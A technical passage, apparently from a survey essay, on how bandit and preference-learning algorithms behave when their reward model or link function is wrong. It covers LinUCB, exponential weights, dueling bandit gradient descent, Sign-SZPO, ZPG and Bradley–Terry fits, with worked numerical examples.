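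The lower bound stops growing after (k − 1)/2 rounds. If there are far fewer actions than rounds, the learner can try them all and then keep the best one, so the wrong features cause no lasting loss. With 1,000 actions, 100 features and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.013 per round for the first 500 rounds, much less than ε√d = 0.1. The upper and lower bounds share the factor √d but differ by logarithmic factors, including √(8 log k), which is about 7 for 1,000 actions.

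This factor does not appear in ordinary prediction from a fixed source of data, where the average squared error is of order d/n + ε². A bandit learner acts on its highest prediction, which is more likely than most to be too high.

These results are evidence against the strong form of the claim about gradient methods. Phased elimination fits a linear model, and its loss per round goes to zero as ε does, so a model-based learner can degrade gracefully. Softmax policy gradient with shared features has no comparable guarantee, because Mei and colleagues proved that it can fail even when ε is zero. The lower bound covers every algorithm, including gradient learners.

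### LinUCB and repeated data

Another standard learner, LinUCB, also fits a linear model by least squares. It adds to each prediction a bonus that is larger for actions with more uncertain rewards, then takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as data accumulates, but the model's error does not, so the bonus can become too small to cover the error in a prediction.

Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features in which the available actions change over time. The best linear model has weights ½ and −½. During the first half of the rounds, the only available action alternates between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). The model predicts rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2 for these actions, but the true rewards are −ε/2 and ε/2, so LinUCB learns weights close to −½ and ½. In the second half, LinUCB can choose between (2, 1), which has reward ½, and (0, 0), which has reward 0. It estimates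 the reward of (2, 1) as about −½, so it chooses (0, 0), which gives no information about the weights. It therefore loses ½ in every remaining round, however small ε is.

This happens only if the first half is long enough to shrink the bonus, which takes roughly 100 million rounds in total with ε = 0.01 and the standard bonus. LinUCB avoids this failure if the bonus for each prediction also includes the largest shift that errors of size ε could have caused in it, but calculating that shift requires knowing ε.

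A softmax policy gradient learner with the same features would do well here. Only one action is available in the first half, so the learner would have no probabilities to adjust and would enter the second half with even odds. Each reward of ½ would then make (2, 1) more likely. This is a clear case of the weak form of the claim, although the learner that fails is not Bayesian.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, found another way to repair LinUCB. Their version refits the model only when the chosen action's reward is still uncertain and discards the rest of the data. This limits the effect of the model's error on a prediction, which grows with the square root of the number of observations in the fit. They point out that linear Thompson sampling, like ordinary LinUCB, uses all the data it collects.

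If the model's error ε is below about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap and d is the number of features, total regret provably stays below a fixed limit of order d²/Δ with high probability, however long the learner runs, even if the model remains wrong. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the gap would have to be at least about 0.1, ignoring logarithms and constants.

Above a similar threshold, features can provably be worthless. Any learner with sublinear regret on every problem of this kind loses about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of actions. After that, it can do no better than a learner that treats the actions separately. The two results leave a wide range of errors uncovered. With 100 features and 1,000 actions, the negative result applies only when the error is more than about 2.2 times the gap.

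In a simulation with 16 features, 100 actions, an error of 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18, Zhang and colleagues' version of LinUCB had an average regret of 236 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 405 for ordinary LinUCB. This result depended on the threshold for discarding data, and a threshold 2.6 times as high raised the average to 1,790. Their proof sets the threshold from the gap, which is normally unknown. They also show that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, has a similar guarantee without requiring the gap as an input, but its regret in the simulation was 748.

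### Testing the model

A learner could also check whether its features work before relying on them. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) begins by proving that any algorithm with regret of order d√n on every linear problem has linear regret on some problem where only one arm departs from the linear model.

Suppose there are d = 10 features, 1,001 arms and n = 1,000,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, a regret of d√n allows about 10,000 plays of arms other than the best one. That averages 10 plays for each of the other 1,000 arms, so at least one of them gets no more than 10. If that arm is actually the best, contrary to what its features suggest, the learner is quite likely to miss it. A learner that takes full advantage of a linear model, whether gradient-based or not, is therefore vulnerable to a single arm that doesn't fit the model.

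Their algorithm tests for more widespread departures from linearity. It plays d + 1 arms a fixed number of times each, fits the linear model to d of them and predicts the average of the remaining one. If the prediction and the observed average agree within their margins of error, the algorithm runs LinUCB from then on. Otherwise, it ignores the features and runs UCB, which keeps a separate average and bonus for each arm. Regret is of order d√n if the model is linear and √(kn) if many arms clearly depart from it.

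This automates the model checking that Gelman and Shalizi recommend, and it has the same weakness, since a check can find only what is in the data. If one of 1,000 arms is exceptional and there are 20 features, a test of 21 randomly chosen arms has a 2.1% chance of including it. Even when many arms are exceptional, the regret bound has a small term that grows linearly with n, because the test sometimes gives the wrong answer.

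Ghosh and colleagues tried the algorithm on search-ranking data from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit was off by 0.15 on average, compared with an average reward of 1.13. With 70 plays per tested arm, or 3,570 rounds of testing, the algorithm correctly switched to estimating each arm's average reward separately, but with 10 plays per arm it accepted the linear model and had high regret.

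### Errors that shrink near the best action

Regret can be sublinear despite a wrong model if the model's error on each action is at most ρ times that action's suboptimality gap. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove that LinUCB with its usual bonus has regret of order √n when ρ is below about 1/(8d√log n). For phased elimination, ρ can be as large as 1/(16√d).

With 100 features and a million rounds, the two limits are roughly 0.0004 and 0.006. For an action whose reward is 0.5 below the best, LinUCB's guarantee therefore tolerates an error of about 0.0002, and phased elimination's tolerates about 0.003. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, but some of the dependence on d is unavoidable. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) proved in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that sublinear regret is impossible in general once ρ exceeds about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This disproved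 an earlier conjecture by Liu, Yin and Wang that sublinear regret is possible with a constant ρ.

The same work connects this kind of error to corrupted feedback, by treating each wrong prediction as if someone had tampered with a linear reward. Let C be the sum of the model's errors on the actions that the learner actually takes. Each error is at most ρ times the action's gap, and the gaps add up to the regret, so C is at most ρ times the regret. Now take any algorithm for corrupted feedback whose regret is at most A√n + B·C. Then

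regret ≤ A√n + Bρ · regret.

If Bρ is at most 1/4, the regret is at most (4/3)A√n. The full proof by Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues covers complications such as algorithms that need a limit on C in advance, and its bound has a constant of 6 and a small additional term. A learner that takes better actions also faces smaller errors, so the errors can't keep its loss high.

The best possible B for linear models is of order d, so this argument needs ρ below about 1/d, which is stricter than the 1/√d that a specialized algorithm can handle. However, the argument works for almost any algorithm and extends to reinforcement learning.

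### Large errors that do no harm

Banerjee and Gopalan's robust observation region, where every fitted model ranks the best action first, does not limit the size of the misspecification error. The learner's data can mix actions in infinitely many proportions, but only a finite number of fits need to be checked. With d features, a linear model can exactly match the rewards of any d actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent. Every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these exact fits, so if they all rank the best action first, every least-squares fit does too.

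For problems inside the region by some margin, they prove regret of order √n for both LinUCB and ε-greedy. The ε-greedy algorithm takes the action with the highest prediction, except for an occasional random choice (ε is the probability of that choice, not the model's error). In their version, this probability is 1/√t in round t, which gives about 2,000 random choices in a million rounds. Neither algorithm needs modification or knowledge of the model's error.

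In the 2026 version of the paper, Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that this explains why learners with approximate models so often succeed in practice. It may, but the theorems do not establish how many practical problems fall inside the region. The shop that fits a straight line to revenue is outside it, because no sloping line ranks $5 first.

Banerjee and Gopalan's condition resembles the ordering conditions for policy gradient, but neither implies the other. Softmax policy gradient needs one linear function that ranks all the actions correctly, together with a condition on how the features interact. Banerjee and Gopalan's condition requires every fit to rank the best action first, but the other actions can come in any order.

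| Problem | ε-greedy with a linear model | Softmax policy gradient, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions worth 6, 7, 8 and 9, with features (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −2) | Can settle on the action worth 7 | Always reaches 9 |
| Three actions worth 20, 5 and 10, with features 3, 2 and 1 | Regret of order √n | Can settle on the action worth 10 |

The four-action problem is Mei and colleagues' Example 1. Lin and colleagues' corrected theorem guarantees that softmax policy gradient succeeds on it. A model fitted only to the actions worth 6 and 7 has weights (3, 7) and predicts −14 for the best action. A learner that acts on this model keeps choosing the action worth 7. Random exploration may not correct this, because random trials make up a shrinking share of the data.

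In the three-action problem, every exact fit has a positive weight (20/3, 5/2 or 10), so it ranks the action with feature 3 first. But no linear function orders all three actions correctly, since a positive weight ranks the reward of 5 above the reward of 10, and a negative weight ranks the reward of 20 last. If a softmax learner starts with a negative weight that gives the best action a probability of less than about 4%, the comparison between the other two actions dominates its gradient. This pushes the weight further down, and the learner ends up with a reward of 10. If all three actions start equally likely, it reaches a reward of 20.

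So the learner that estimates rewards is safer in one problem, and the learner that follows the gradient is safer in the other. As with the ordering conditions, nobody can verify Banerjee and Gopalan's condition in advance.

### Exponential weights

Some guarantees need no reward model at all. Exponential weights, the method behind EXP3, needs only rewards in a known range, such as 0 to 1. After choosing arm A and receiving a reward R, the learner estimates each arm's loss. The estimate L(a) is (1 − R)/π(A) for the chosen arm and zero for the rest, where π gives the current probabilities. Dividing by π(A) makes the estimates correct on average, because it gives more weight to arms that the learner rarely tries. The new probabilities are proportional to

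π(a) · exp(−ηL(a)),

where η is the step size.

This is a gradient method. The policy's expected loss is a weighted sum of the arms' losses, so its gradient with respect to the probabilities is simply the list of losses. Ordinary gradient descent follows the gradient while limiting the squared distance it moves. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance, and with Kullback–Leibler divergence it chooses the probabilities q that minimize

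η Σ q(a)L(a) + KL(q‖π).

The solution is the exponential weights update.

For k arms and n rounds, the expected regret is at most

log(k)/η + ηnk/2.

The term log(k)/η accounts for the regret from moving from equal probabilities to the best arm, which takes longer with small steps. The other term accounts for the regret from noise in the loss estimates, which adds more with large steps. The step size √(2 log(k)/(nk)) minimizes the bound, giving √(2nk log k). With ten arms and a million rounds, the step size is about 0.0007 and the bound is about 6,800, or 0.007 per round.

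The benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight, and the rewards can change in any way over time. In the earlier example where two arms swap rewards after 500 rounds, the better arm earns 1,000 over the first 1,500 rounds. The softmax policy gradient learner with a step size of 1 falls short of that by more than 200 on average. Exponential weights, with its step size set for 1,500 rounds, falls short by at most 65 on average.

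Exponential weights is also closely related to natural policy gradient, which had a 41% chance of never trying the better of two arms. With one score per arm, the two updates are the same except that exponential weights subtracts a baseline of 1 from each reward. This means the chosen arm's score can only fall, so choosing a bad arm early makes the other arms more likely. Both methods follow gradients, and the guarantee for exponential weights comes from the baseline and the small step size.

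When a simple model is true, a learner that doesn't use it has a much weaker regret bound. Suppose there are a million products, each with 100 features, and rewards are exactly linear in those features. Over a million rounds, the bound for phased elimination is about 53,000, ignoring constants. The bound for exponential weights, which doesn't use the linear model, is over 5 million, more than a learner could lose in that many rounds.

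### Corrupted feedback

The guarantee for exponential weights also covers tampering. Suppose an adversary with total corruption C chooses each change before the learner draws its arm. The guarantee applies to the altered rewards. The changes shift the benchmark arm's total and the learner's total by at most C each, so regret measured on the original rewards is at most 2C higher. With two arms, a million rounds and 30 altered rewards, the bound rises from about 1,665 to about 1,725. The simple learner that tried each arm 100 times and then committed to one lost about 200,000.

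Regret is now measured against the best arm according to the original rewards. When nobody tampers and the reward distributions stay fixed, regret is still of order √n instead of log n. Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm avoids most of this extra regret when there is little corruption, but it assumes that the original rewards come from fixed distributions.

Corruption increases regret more for learners that use features. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that the best possible regret for linear rewards is of order d√n + √d·C when the adversary commits before seeing the learner's choice. If the adversary sees the choice first, and C counts only the changes to the chosen actions, the factor √d becomes d. With 100 features, the 30 altered rewards could add about 300 to the regret in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Only a learner that chooses at random can achieve the lower figure,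 since an adversary can predict a deterministic one. Their elimination algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance, and its guarantee gets worse if that limit is too high, even when no corruption occurs.

They also analyzed a version of exponential weights that uses features. It still assumes that the uncorrupted rewards are linear, with weights that may change from round to round. A permanent error of ε therefore counts as corruption with C = εn, and the regret is again at least ε√d per round. Mirror descent avoids this regret only when it treats the arms separately.

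### Gradients from single values

Exponential weights needs a list of arms, but a price or a dosage can take any value in a range. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) showed how to run gradient descent when the learner sees only one number per round. From its current point x in d dimensions, the learner picks a random direction u of length 1, plays x + δu for some small δ, and observes the function's value f there. It then uses (d/δ)·f·u as its estimate of the gradient. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the function.

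The shop sells 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. If its current price is $4 and δ is $1, it charges either $5 or $3. At $5 it earns $25 and records a slope of +25. At $3 it earns $21 and records a slope of −21. These estimates average to 2, the true slope of revenue at $4. The shop can make them without knowing its demand curve, but each one is off by 23.

A smaller δ keeps the shop closer to its intended price but makes the estimates noisier. The offset adds regret of about δ per round, and the noise adds regret of order √n/δ in total. The sum is smallest when δ is proportional to n^(−1/4), which gives regret of order n^(3/4). Regret is measured against the best single point in hindsight. The losses can change every round, as long as each one is bounded, convex (bowl-shaped) and not too steep. For a shop that maximizes revenue, convexity requires the revenue curve to be concave, like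 an upside-down bowl.

At a million rounds, n^(3/4) is about 32 times as large as √n. A shop that knew demand was a straight line could fit the line and get regret of order √n or better, so making the weaker assumption gives it a much larger regret bound if the simple model is true. Yue and Joachims based Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent on the same idea, but used the outcome of a comparison instead of the observed value.

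## Proofs about learning from comparisons with a wrong link function

A learner that sees only comparisons needs a link function to infer utilities from wins and losses. If it assumes the wrong link, it misjudges the size of utility differences, but not which of two options is better. How much this error harms its decisions depends on whether they rely on those sizes or only on the order.

### What a wrong link distorts

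Suppose the true link is linear, so that an option whose utility is higher by Δ wins with probability 0.5 + 0.1Δ, for differences of up to 5. The learner assumes a logistic link, so it infers a utility difference of log(p/(1 − p)) from a winning probability p. A true difference of 1 gives a win rate of 60%, from which the learner infers a difference of 0.41. A true difference of 4 gives a win rate of 90%, from which it infers 2.20. The learner gets the order right because both links increase with Δ, but it takes the second difference to be 5.4 times the first when it is actually 4 times.

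The wrong link does harm because it shrinks utility differences unevenly. Shrinking them all by the same factor would be harmless, since utilities have no natural unit. When two options are nearly equal, the learner estimates each unit of difference as about 0.4. When they differ by 4.9, and the better option wins 99% of the time, it estimates each unit as 0.94. The choice of link therefore matters most for lopsided comparisons.

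This can reverse a decision when the learner averages over different cases. Suppose we compare two chatbot policies with a baseline on many prompts. Policy A improves on the baseline by 2 on every prompt. Policy B improves on it by 4.5 on half the prompts and is worse by 1 on the rest.

| Policy | First half of prompts | Second half | True average gain | Average logistic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
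| A | +2, wins 70% | +2, wins 70% | 2 | 0.85 |
| B | +4.5, wins 95% | −1, wins 40% | 1.75 | 1.27 |

A is better, but the learner ranks B higher because the logistic curve stretches B's large gains much more than its small losses. Averaging the win rates would have given the right answer here, 70% for A against 67.5% for B, because the true link is a straight line.

A learner that could choose separately for each prompt would not have this problem. It would use B's answers on the first half of the prompts and A's on the second, which requires knowing only which answer is better on each prompt. The size of the difference matters when one decision covers many prompts, or when the same decision can turn out well or badly by chance.

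Noiseless comparisons reveal only how options are ordered. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, illustrate this with three functions of a point's distance from the origin: the distance itself, the logarithm of one plus the distance, and a discontinuous combination of the two. All three rank every pair of points identically, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons takes the same path on each. If the preferences are convex and regular enough, their method finds a nearly best point. It assumes no utility function, so it has no link function to misspecify. But when the chance of a wrong answer depends on how close two options are in utility, the size of the utility difference matters too, and Scheinberg and Xiong leave that case aside.

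### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

Yue and Joachims allow noisy answers, but their algorithm never inverts a link function. In each round, the learner compares its current point w with w + δu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and moves to w + γu only if the new point wins. If a step would leave the allowed region, the learner uses the nearest allowed point instead. For a run of T rounds, δ is proportional to T^(−1/4) and γ to T^(−1/2), so when T is large, the distance between the compared points is much larger than the distance the learner moves.

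Write v for the utility, σ for the true link and d for the number of dimensions. When δ is small, the new point wins with a probability of about

1/2 + σ′(0) · δ · ⟨∇v(w), u⟩,

where σ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. Opposite directions are equally likely, so the 1/2 cancels out on average. What remains is an average move of

γ · σ′(0) · (δ/d) · ∇v(w).

The learner's average step points along the utility gradient under any smooth link that has a positive slope at zero, and the link affects only the learner's speed. This slope is 0.25 for the standard logistic link and 0.1 for the linear link above, so the learner would move 2.5 times as fast under the logistic link.

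The regret bound needs more than this local argument. Yue and Joachims assume that the allowed region is convex and fits in a ball of radius R, and that utility is strictly concave, so it has a single peak. The link must be symmetric and S-shaped, bending upwards below zero and downwards above it. Neither the utility nor the link may be too steep, and the link's slope may not change too abruptly. Expected regret, counted in lost winning probability for both options, is then at most

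2λ · √(26RdL) · T^(3/4),

where L limits how fast winning probabilities change with w, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. This is the same T^(3/4) that Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan obtained for a learner that observes a number in each round.

With ten dimensions, R = 1 and L = 0.25, the bound is about 0.5 per round after a million rounds and 0.16 after a hundred million. Under a logistic link, even choosing the worst possible pair of points loses at most about 0.76 per round, so the guarantee takes many rounds to become useful.

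The learner does need L to set δ, and L depends on the unknown link, but a bad guess does little harm. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to 1/δ and a term proportional to δ, and the ideal δ makes them equal. Since that δ is proportional to 1/√L, a guess for L that is four times too high or too low makes δ wrong by a factor of 2 and raises the bound by about 25% on a long run. The bound worsens gradually, as the common claim says of gradient methods, because the learner uses only the outcome of each comparison.

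The assumptions about the link still matter. If people choose at random whenever two options differ by less than 0.5 in utility, the link is flat around zero. A new point close to the current one then wins half the time, whichever direction it lies in, so the learner moves at random.

### Moving by the sign of a vote

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning with an unknown link function. The learner adjusts the d parameters θ of a policy. Each episode the policy produces lasts H steps and earns a total reward between 0 and H, which the learner never sees.

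1. Draw a random vector v from a normal distribution, and form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small number.
2. Run both policies to get N pairs of batches, with D episodes in each batch.
3. Ask a judge which batch in each pair is better, and count the votes.
4. Add αv to the parameters if the second policy wins the majority, and subtract αv if it loses.

Write V(θ) for the policy's expected reward. For small μ, the second policy is better by about μ⟨∇V, v⟩, so a correct vote reveals the sign of ⟨∇V, v⟩. If the sign is positive, v points uphill and the learner follows it. If the sign is negative, the learner moves along −v, which also points uphill. For example, with a gradient of (3, 4) and v = (1, −1), the inner product is −1. The second policy loses the vote, and the learner moves in the direction (−1, 1), whose inner product with the gradient is +1. In general, the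 inner product of the step with the gradient is α|⟨∇V, v⟩|, which averages

α · √(2/π) · ‖∇V‖,

or about 0.8 times α times the gradient's length. Individual steps are noisy, but their average lies exactly along the gradient.

The average step is as long on a steep slope as on a gentle one, because voting discards magnitudes. The learning rate α therefore has to shrink over time, and in the theorem it is proportional to √(H/(dt)) in iteration t.

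After T iterations, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly selected point of the run is at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating a gradient from random perturbations. The second comes from counting a finite number of votes, and halving it takes 16 times as many. A judge who is more sensitive to small differences has a larger σ′(0), which makes this term smaller.

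The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but it doesn't bound regret. That point could be on a poor plateau, like those where softmax policy gradient gets stuck. The theorem also requires a suitable perturbation size μ, because the linear approximation is inaccurate when μ is too large, and the judge can't tell the two policies apart when it is too small.

The quantity ε_D describes this last difficulty. When each batch has D episodes, a policy may need to lead by ε_D in expected reward before votes reliably favor it. Zhang and Ying give an example with one episode per batch. The current policy always earns 1. The new policy earns 2 with probability q, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. This second case averages 1, so the new policy's expected reward is 1 + q, which is better than the current policy's for every positive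 q.

If the judge always picks the episode with the higher reward, the new policy wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8q, so it wins a majority of votes only when q exceeds 3/8. With a logistic link, the threshold is 0.277. At q = 0.2, the new policy is worth 1.2 but wins only 47.5% of comparisons under the logistic link, so after ten thousand votes the learner would almost certainly move the wrong way. With a linear link, the average vote depends only on the average difference in reward, so the threshold is zero.

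The problem in this example comes from skewed rewards, not from noise in general. If the gamble instead paid 2 or 0 with equal probability, a judge who always picks the higher reward would favor the new policy at every positive q. Larger batches help because average rewards are less skewed than rewards from single episodes, and ε_D shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. But a person may not be able to compare two batches of a hundred episodes each.

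Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, study a learner that steps according to which of two noisy evaluations came out lower. Their upper bound on the gradient also leaves an error that more rounds do not remove, since it falls like 1/√T towards a floor set by the noise in the evaluations and their gradients. The bound does not show that the learner must stop at that floor, though Zhang and Ying's gamble proves that some such limit exists.

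Sign-SZPO needs no formula for the link, but it assumes that there is one underlying reward and that the probability of winning depends only on the difference in reward. The link must also be smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. Symmetry fails if, for example, judges favor whichever batch they see first, so that equal batches split 60 to 40. If the learner then always shows the new policy first and the link otherwise has a slope of 0.1, a policy that is worse by 0.9 still wins 51% of votes. Showing the two in random order would restore the symmetry.

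### Inverting an assumed link

Sign-SZPO modifies an earlier algorithm, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), which Zhang and Ying (2024) designed for a known link function in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. The learner again runs the current policy and a perturbed one, but it shows each pair of episodes to M judges. It inverts the link to convert the share of judges who preferred the perturbed policy's episode into a difference in reward. It then averages these differences over N pairs and steps along the perturbation in proportion to the average. ZPG therefore estimates the size of the improvement as well as its sign.

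When the link is correct, this works. The bound on the squared length of the gradient is of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N,

and all three terms vanish with enough data. The square root of the first term is √(Hd/T), the same as for Sign-SZPO, so the two methods need a similar number of iterations. ZPG has no counterpart to ε_D, but it needs many judges for each pair, because inverting a link magnifies errors. Under a logistic link, mistaking a 99% share for 99.5% changes the reading from 4.60 to 5.29. If every judge agrees, the reading would be infinite, so the algorithm caps the shares slightly short of 0 and 1.

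This flattening of the logistic curve also affects learners that fit a reward model. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that earlier regret bounds often contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of utilities. Their learner chooses each opponent to make the comparisons informative, which removes this factor from the leading term of the bound. The proof assumes that the logistic link is exactly right and that the class of reward models contains the true one.

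Zhang and Ying argue that ZPG with a wrong link still estimates the sign of each improvement correctly and only its size incorrectly. It then behaves like Sign-SZPO with a learning rate that varies uncontrolled from step to step. It may overshoot, but it can reach the same solution if the overall learning rate is low enough. In the example with the linear link, its steps would be between 0.4 and 0.94 times the intended length.

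That argument is sound when the two policies' outcomes do not vary by chance. When they vary, ZPG averages readings from many pairs, and the reversal between A and B can recur. Suppose the new policy beats the current one by 4 in one episode out of six and falls short by 1 in the other five, so that it is worse by 1/6 on average. If the true link is linear and ZPG assumes a logistic one, it computes (2.20 − 5 × 0.405)/6, which is about +0.03, and moves towards the worse policy.

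| Problem | True change in expected reward | New policy's share of votes | ZPG's estimate, assuming a logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| True link linear: +4 in one episode of six, −1 in the others | −0.17 | 48.3% (correctly loses) | +0.03 (wrong sign) |
| True link logistic: the gamble above with q = 0.2 | +0.20 | 47.5% (wrongly loses) | +0.20 (correct) |

The figures assume enough votes and judges to remove sampling error. Each method errs in the problem that the other gets right. A vote averages winning probabilities, so it reflects average reward when the true link is close to a straight line over the differences that occur. ZPG averages the reward differences it infers using the assumed link, so it reflects average reward when that link matches the true one up to a change of units. Ignoring the link is therefore safer than assuming a wrong one only in some problems. Both methods are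 safe if chance differences between episodes are small, because every smooth link is close to a straight line near zero.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry scores

A learner can instead fit a model to all its comparisons at once. In this case a wrong link can be surprisingly harmless. Suppose the learner gives each option i its own score s(i) and compares every pair K times. Let a(i, j) be the number of times i beats j, and let σ now be the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

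a(i, j) · log σ(s(i) − s(j)).

*Wilks' theorems in the β-model*, a 2022 paper on the statistics of this model, uses the same set-up; *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) obtains the fitted scores by setting the derivative for each score to zero. Written out for option i, that condition is

W(i) = K · Σ σ(s(i) − s(j)),

where W(i) is the total number of wins for i and the sum runs over all other options j. The model's predicted number of wins must equal the actual number for every option.

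If s(i) > s(k), the model gives i a better chance than k against every third option, and a better than even chance against k. The right-hand side is therefore larger for i, so W(i) > W(k). The fitted scores thus rank the options by total wins, even if the model is wrong. The simple form of the condition is special to the logistic curve. For most other links, the derivative gives some comparisons more weight than others.

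In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a version for unlimited data from uniformly random pairs, with a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. They call an option's average win rate its Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

If every option has a single utility and the true link is increasing, an option with a higher utility is more likely to beat any given opponent. With enough balanced data, it wins more comparisons and gets a higher fitted score. A Bradley–Terry learner with a separate score for each option therefore ranks the options correctly under any increasing, symmetric link. This counts against the idea that only learners that follow outcomes directly are robust to a wrong link.

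Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry fit minimizes an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and predicted winning probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights do not change the fit when the Bradley–Terry model is true, but they determine which probabilities the fit gets right when the model is false.

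An example shows how the order can change. Let four options have the following utilities, with the linear link from before: bottom 0, middle 2, good 4 and best 4.5. The data contain only three kinds of comparison. Good beats bottom 90% of the time, middle beats bottom 70%, and best beats middle 75%. The Bradley–Terry model can match all three figures exactly, with these scores:

| Option | True utility | Fitted score |
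|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.85 |
| Best | 4.5 | 0.85 + 1.10 = 1.95 |
| Good | 4 | 2.20 |

The learner ranks the good option above the best one because it estimates the good option's advantage over the bottom option from one lopsided comparison, and the logistic curve exaggerates that gap. It estimates the best option's advantage by adding up two closer comparisons. The fit matches the data perfectly, so checking it against those data would not reveal a problem. If the learner compared all six pairs equally often, the best option would have an average win rate of 75%, against 68% for the good one, and the order would be right.

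Counting wins does not correct for unbalanced data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that if some pairs are never compared, the order by Borda count can differ from the Bradley–Terry order even when the model is true. For instance, an option that has met only weak opponents wins more often than it would if it had met every opponent.

Another approach is to estimate the link together with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic curve with a fitted curve that only has to be non-decreasing. This curve can have flat stretches, where options with different scores have the same predicted chance of winning. The paper therefore recommends ranking options by their average predicted win rate rather than by their scores.

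Even with a correct link function, the learned scores may not measure how useful an answer is. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right whenever the winner and loser of each comparison come independently from two fixed sources. For example, a dataset might label every answer from a strong chatbot as better than every answer from a weak one. An answer's score is then the natural logarithm of the strong chatbot's probability of giving it divided by the weak chatbot's. An answer that the strong chatbot gives three times as often as the weak one scores 1.10, regardless of whether it is useful.

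### Posterior learners with the wrong link

A posterior learner that uses Bradley–Terry scores has the same strengths and weaknesses as the likelihood fit. If the share of comparisons for each pair is fixed, Berk's theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on the scores with the smallest weighted divergence, which Pukdee and colleagues describe. With balanced data, the learner will rank the options correctly even if the link is wrong.

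But the learner's own choices soon unbalance the data. Suppose Thompson sampling picks the two options in each comparison by taking the top-scoring option in each of two posterior draws. If it starts with no data, it should compare the good option with the best one many times before ruling either out. The best option wins 55% of those comparisons, and as they come to dominate the data, the fit has to match them, so the learner's choices help to correct the error.

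The outcome is different if the learner starts with a log of old comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons for each of the three pairs in the table, the good option's fitted lead over the best option is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.046. The posterior probability that the best option is better is roughly one in 40 million. Thompson sampling will therefore nearly always draw the good option twice and compare it with itself, and it learns nothing from that comparison. It loses 0.1 per round, counting both options, and will typically run for millions of rounds before trying the comparison that could correct it.

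A learner that fits the same scores by gradient steps and always plays the top-scoring option would get stuck in the same way, because the link is wrong and the log has no direct comparison between the good option and the best one. But a learner that started at the good option and compared it directly with the best one would soon switch to the best one, because it uses the outcome of that comparison and ignores the old chain of inferences.

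### When no single utility exists

All the results so far assume that each option has one utility, but preferences need not fit this assumption. Suppose a population has three groups of equal size, and everyone chooses without error. The first group ranks the options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two times out of three.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that such cycles make the meaning of "best arm" much less obvious for comparisons than for rewards. No option in this example beats all the others, so regret is undefined until someone chooses another benchmark. Ranking by average win rate gives a three-way tie. Another possible benchmark, which always exists, is a random mixture of the options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. Here it picks each option a third of the time.

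A Bradley–Terry fit to balanced comparisons gives all three options the same score. If the data contain only comparisons of a with b and of b with c, the fit ranks a first and predicts that a beats c 80% of the time, when a actually beats c 33% of the time. The model class contains no correct model for either the posterior or the gradient version of the learner, and the ranking each reaches depends on which pairs it has compared.

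Learners that follow comparisons can fail to converge. For example, if options are points on a plane and people always prefer a small step counterclockwise around the center, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, Sign-SZPO and ZPG would all keep circling. People would prefer each new point to the previous one, but no utility function can represent these cyclic preferences.

In a mixed population, a Bradley–Terry fit can fail to rank the majority's favorite first, even when majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three options a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. Option a beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b always beats c, so its average win rate is 70%, against 60% for a, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts b first if each pair is compared equally often. Without c, the fit would put a first. A learner that compares mostly a with b also ranks a above b.

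Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can exploit this. If the 60% group pretended to prefer c to b, the average win rate of b would fall to 40%, and a would come first. They also show that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover each option's average utility across the population, which comparisons alone generally do not reveal.

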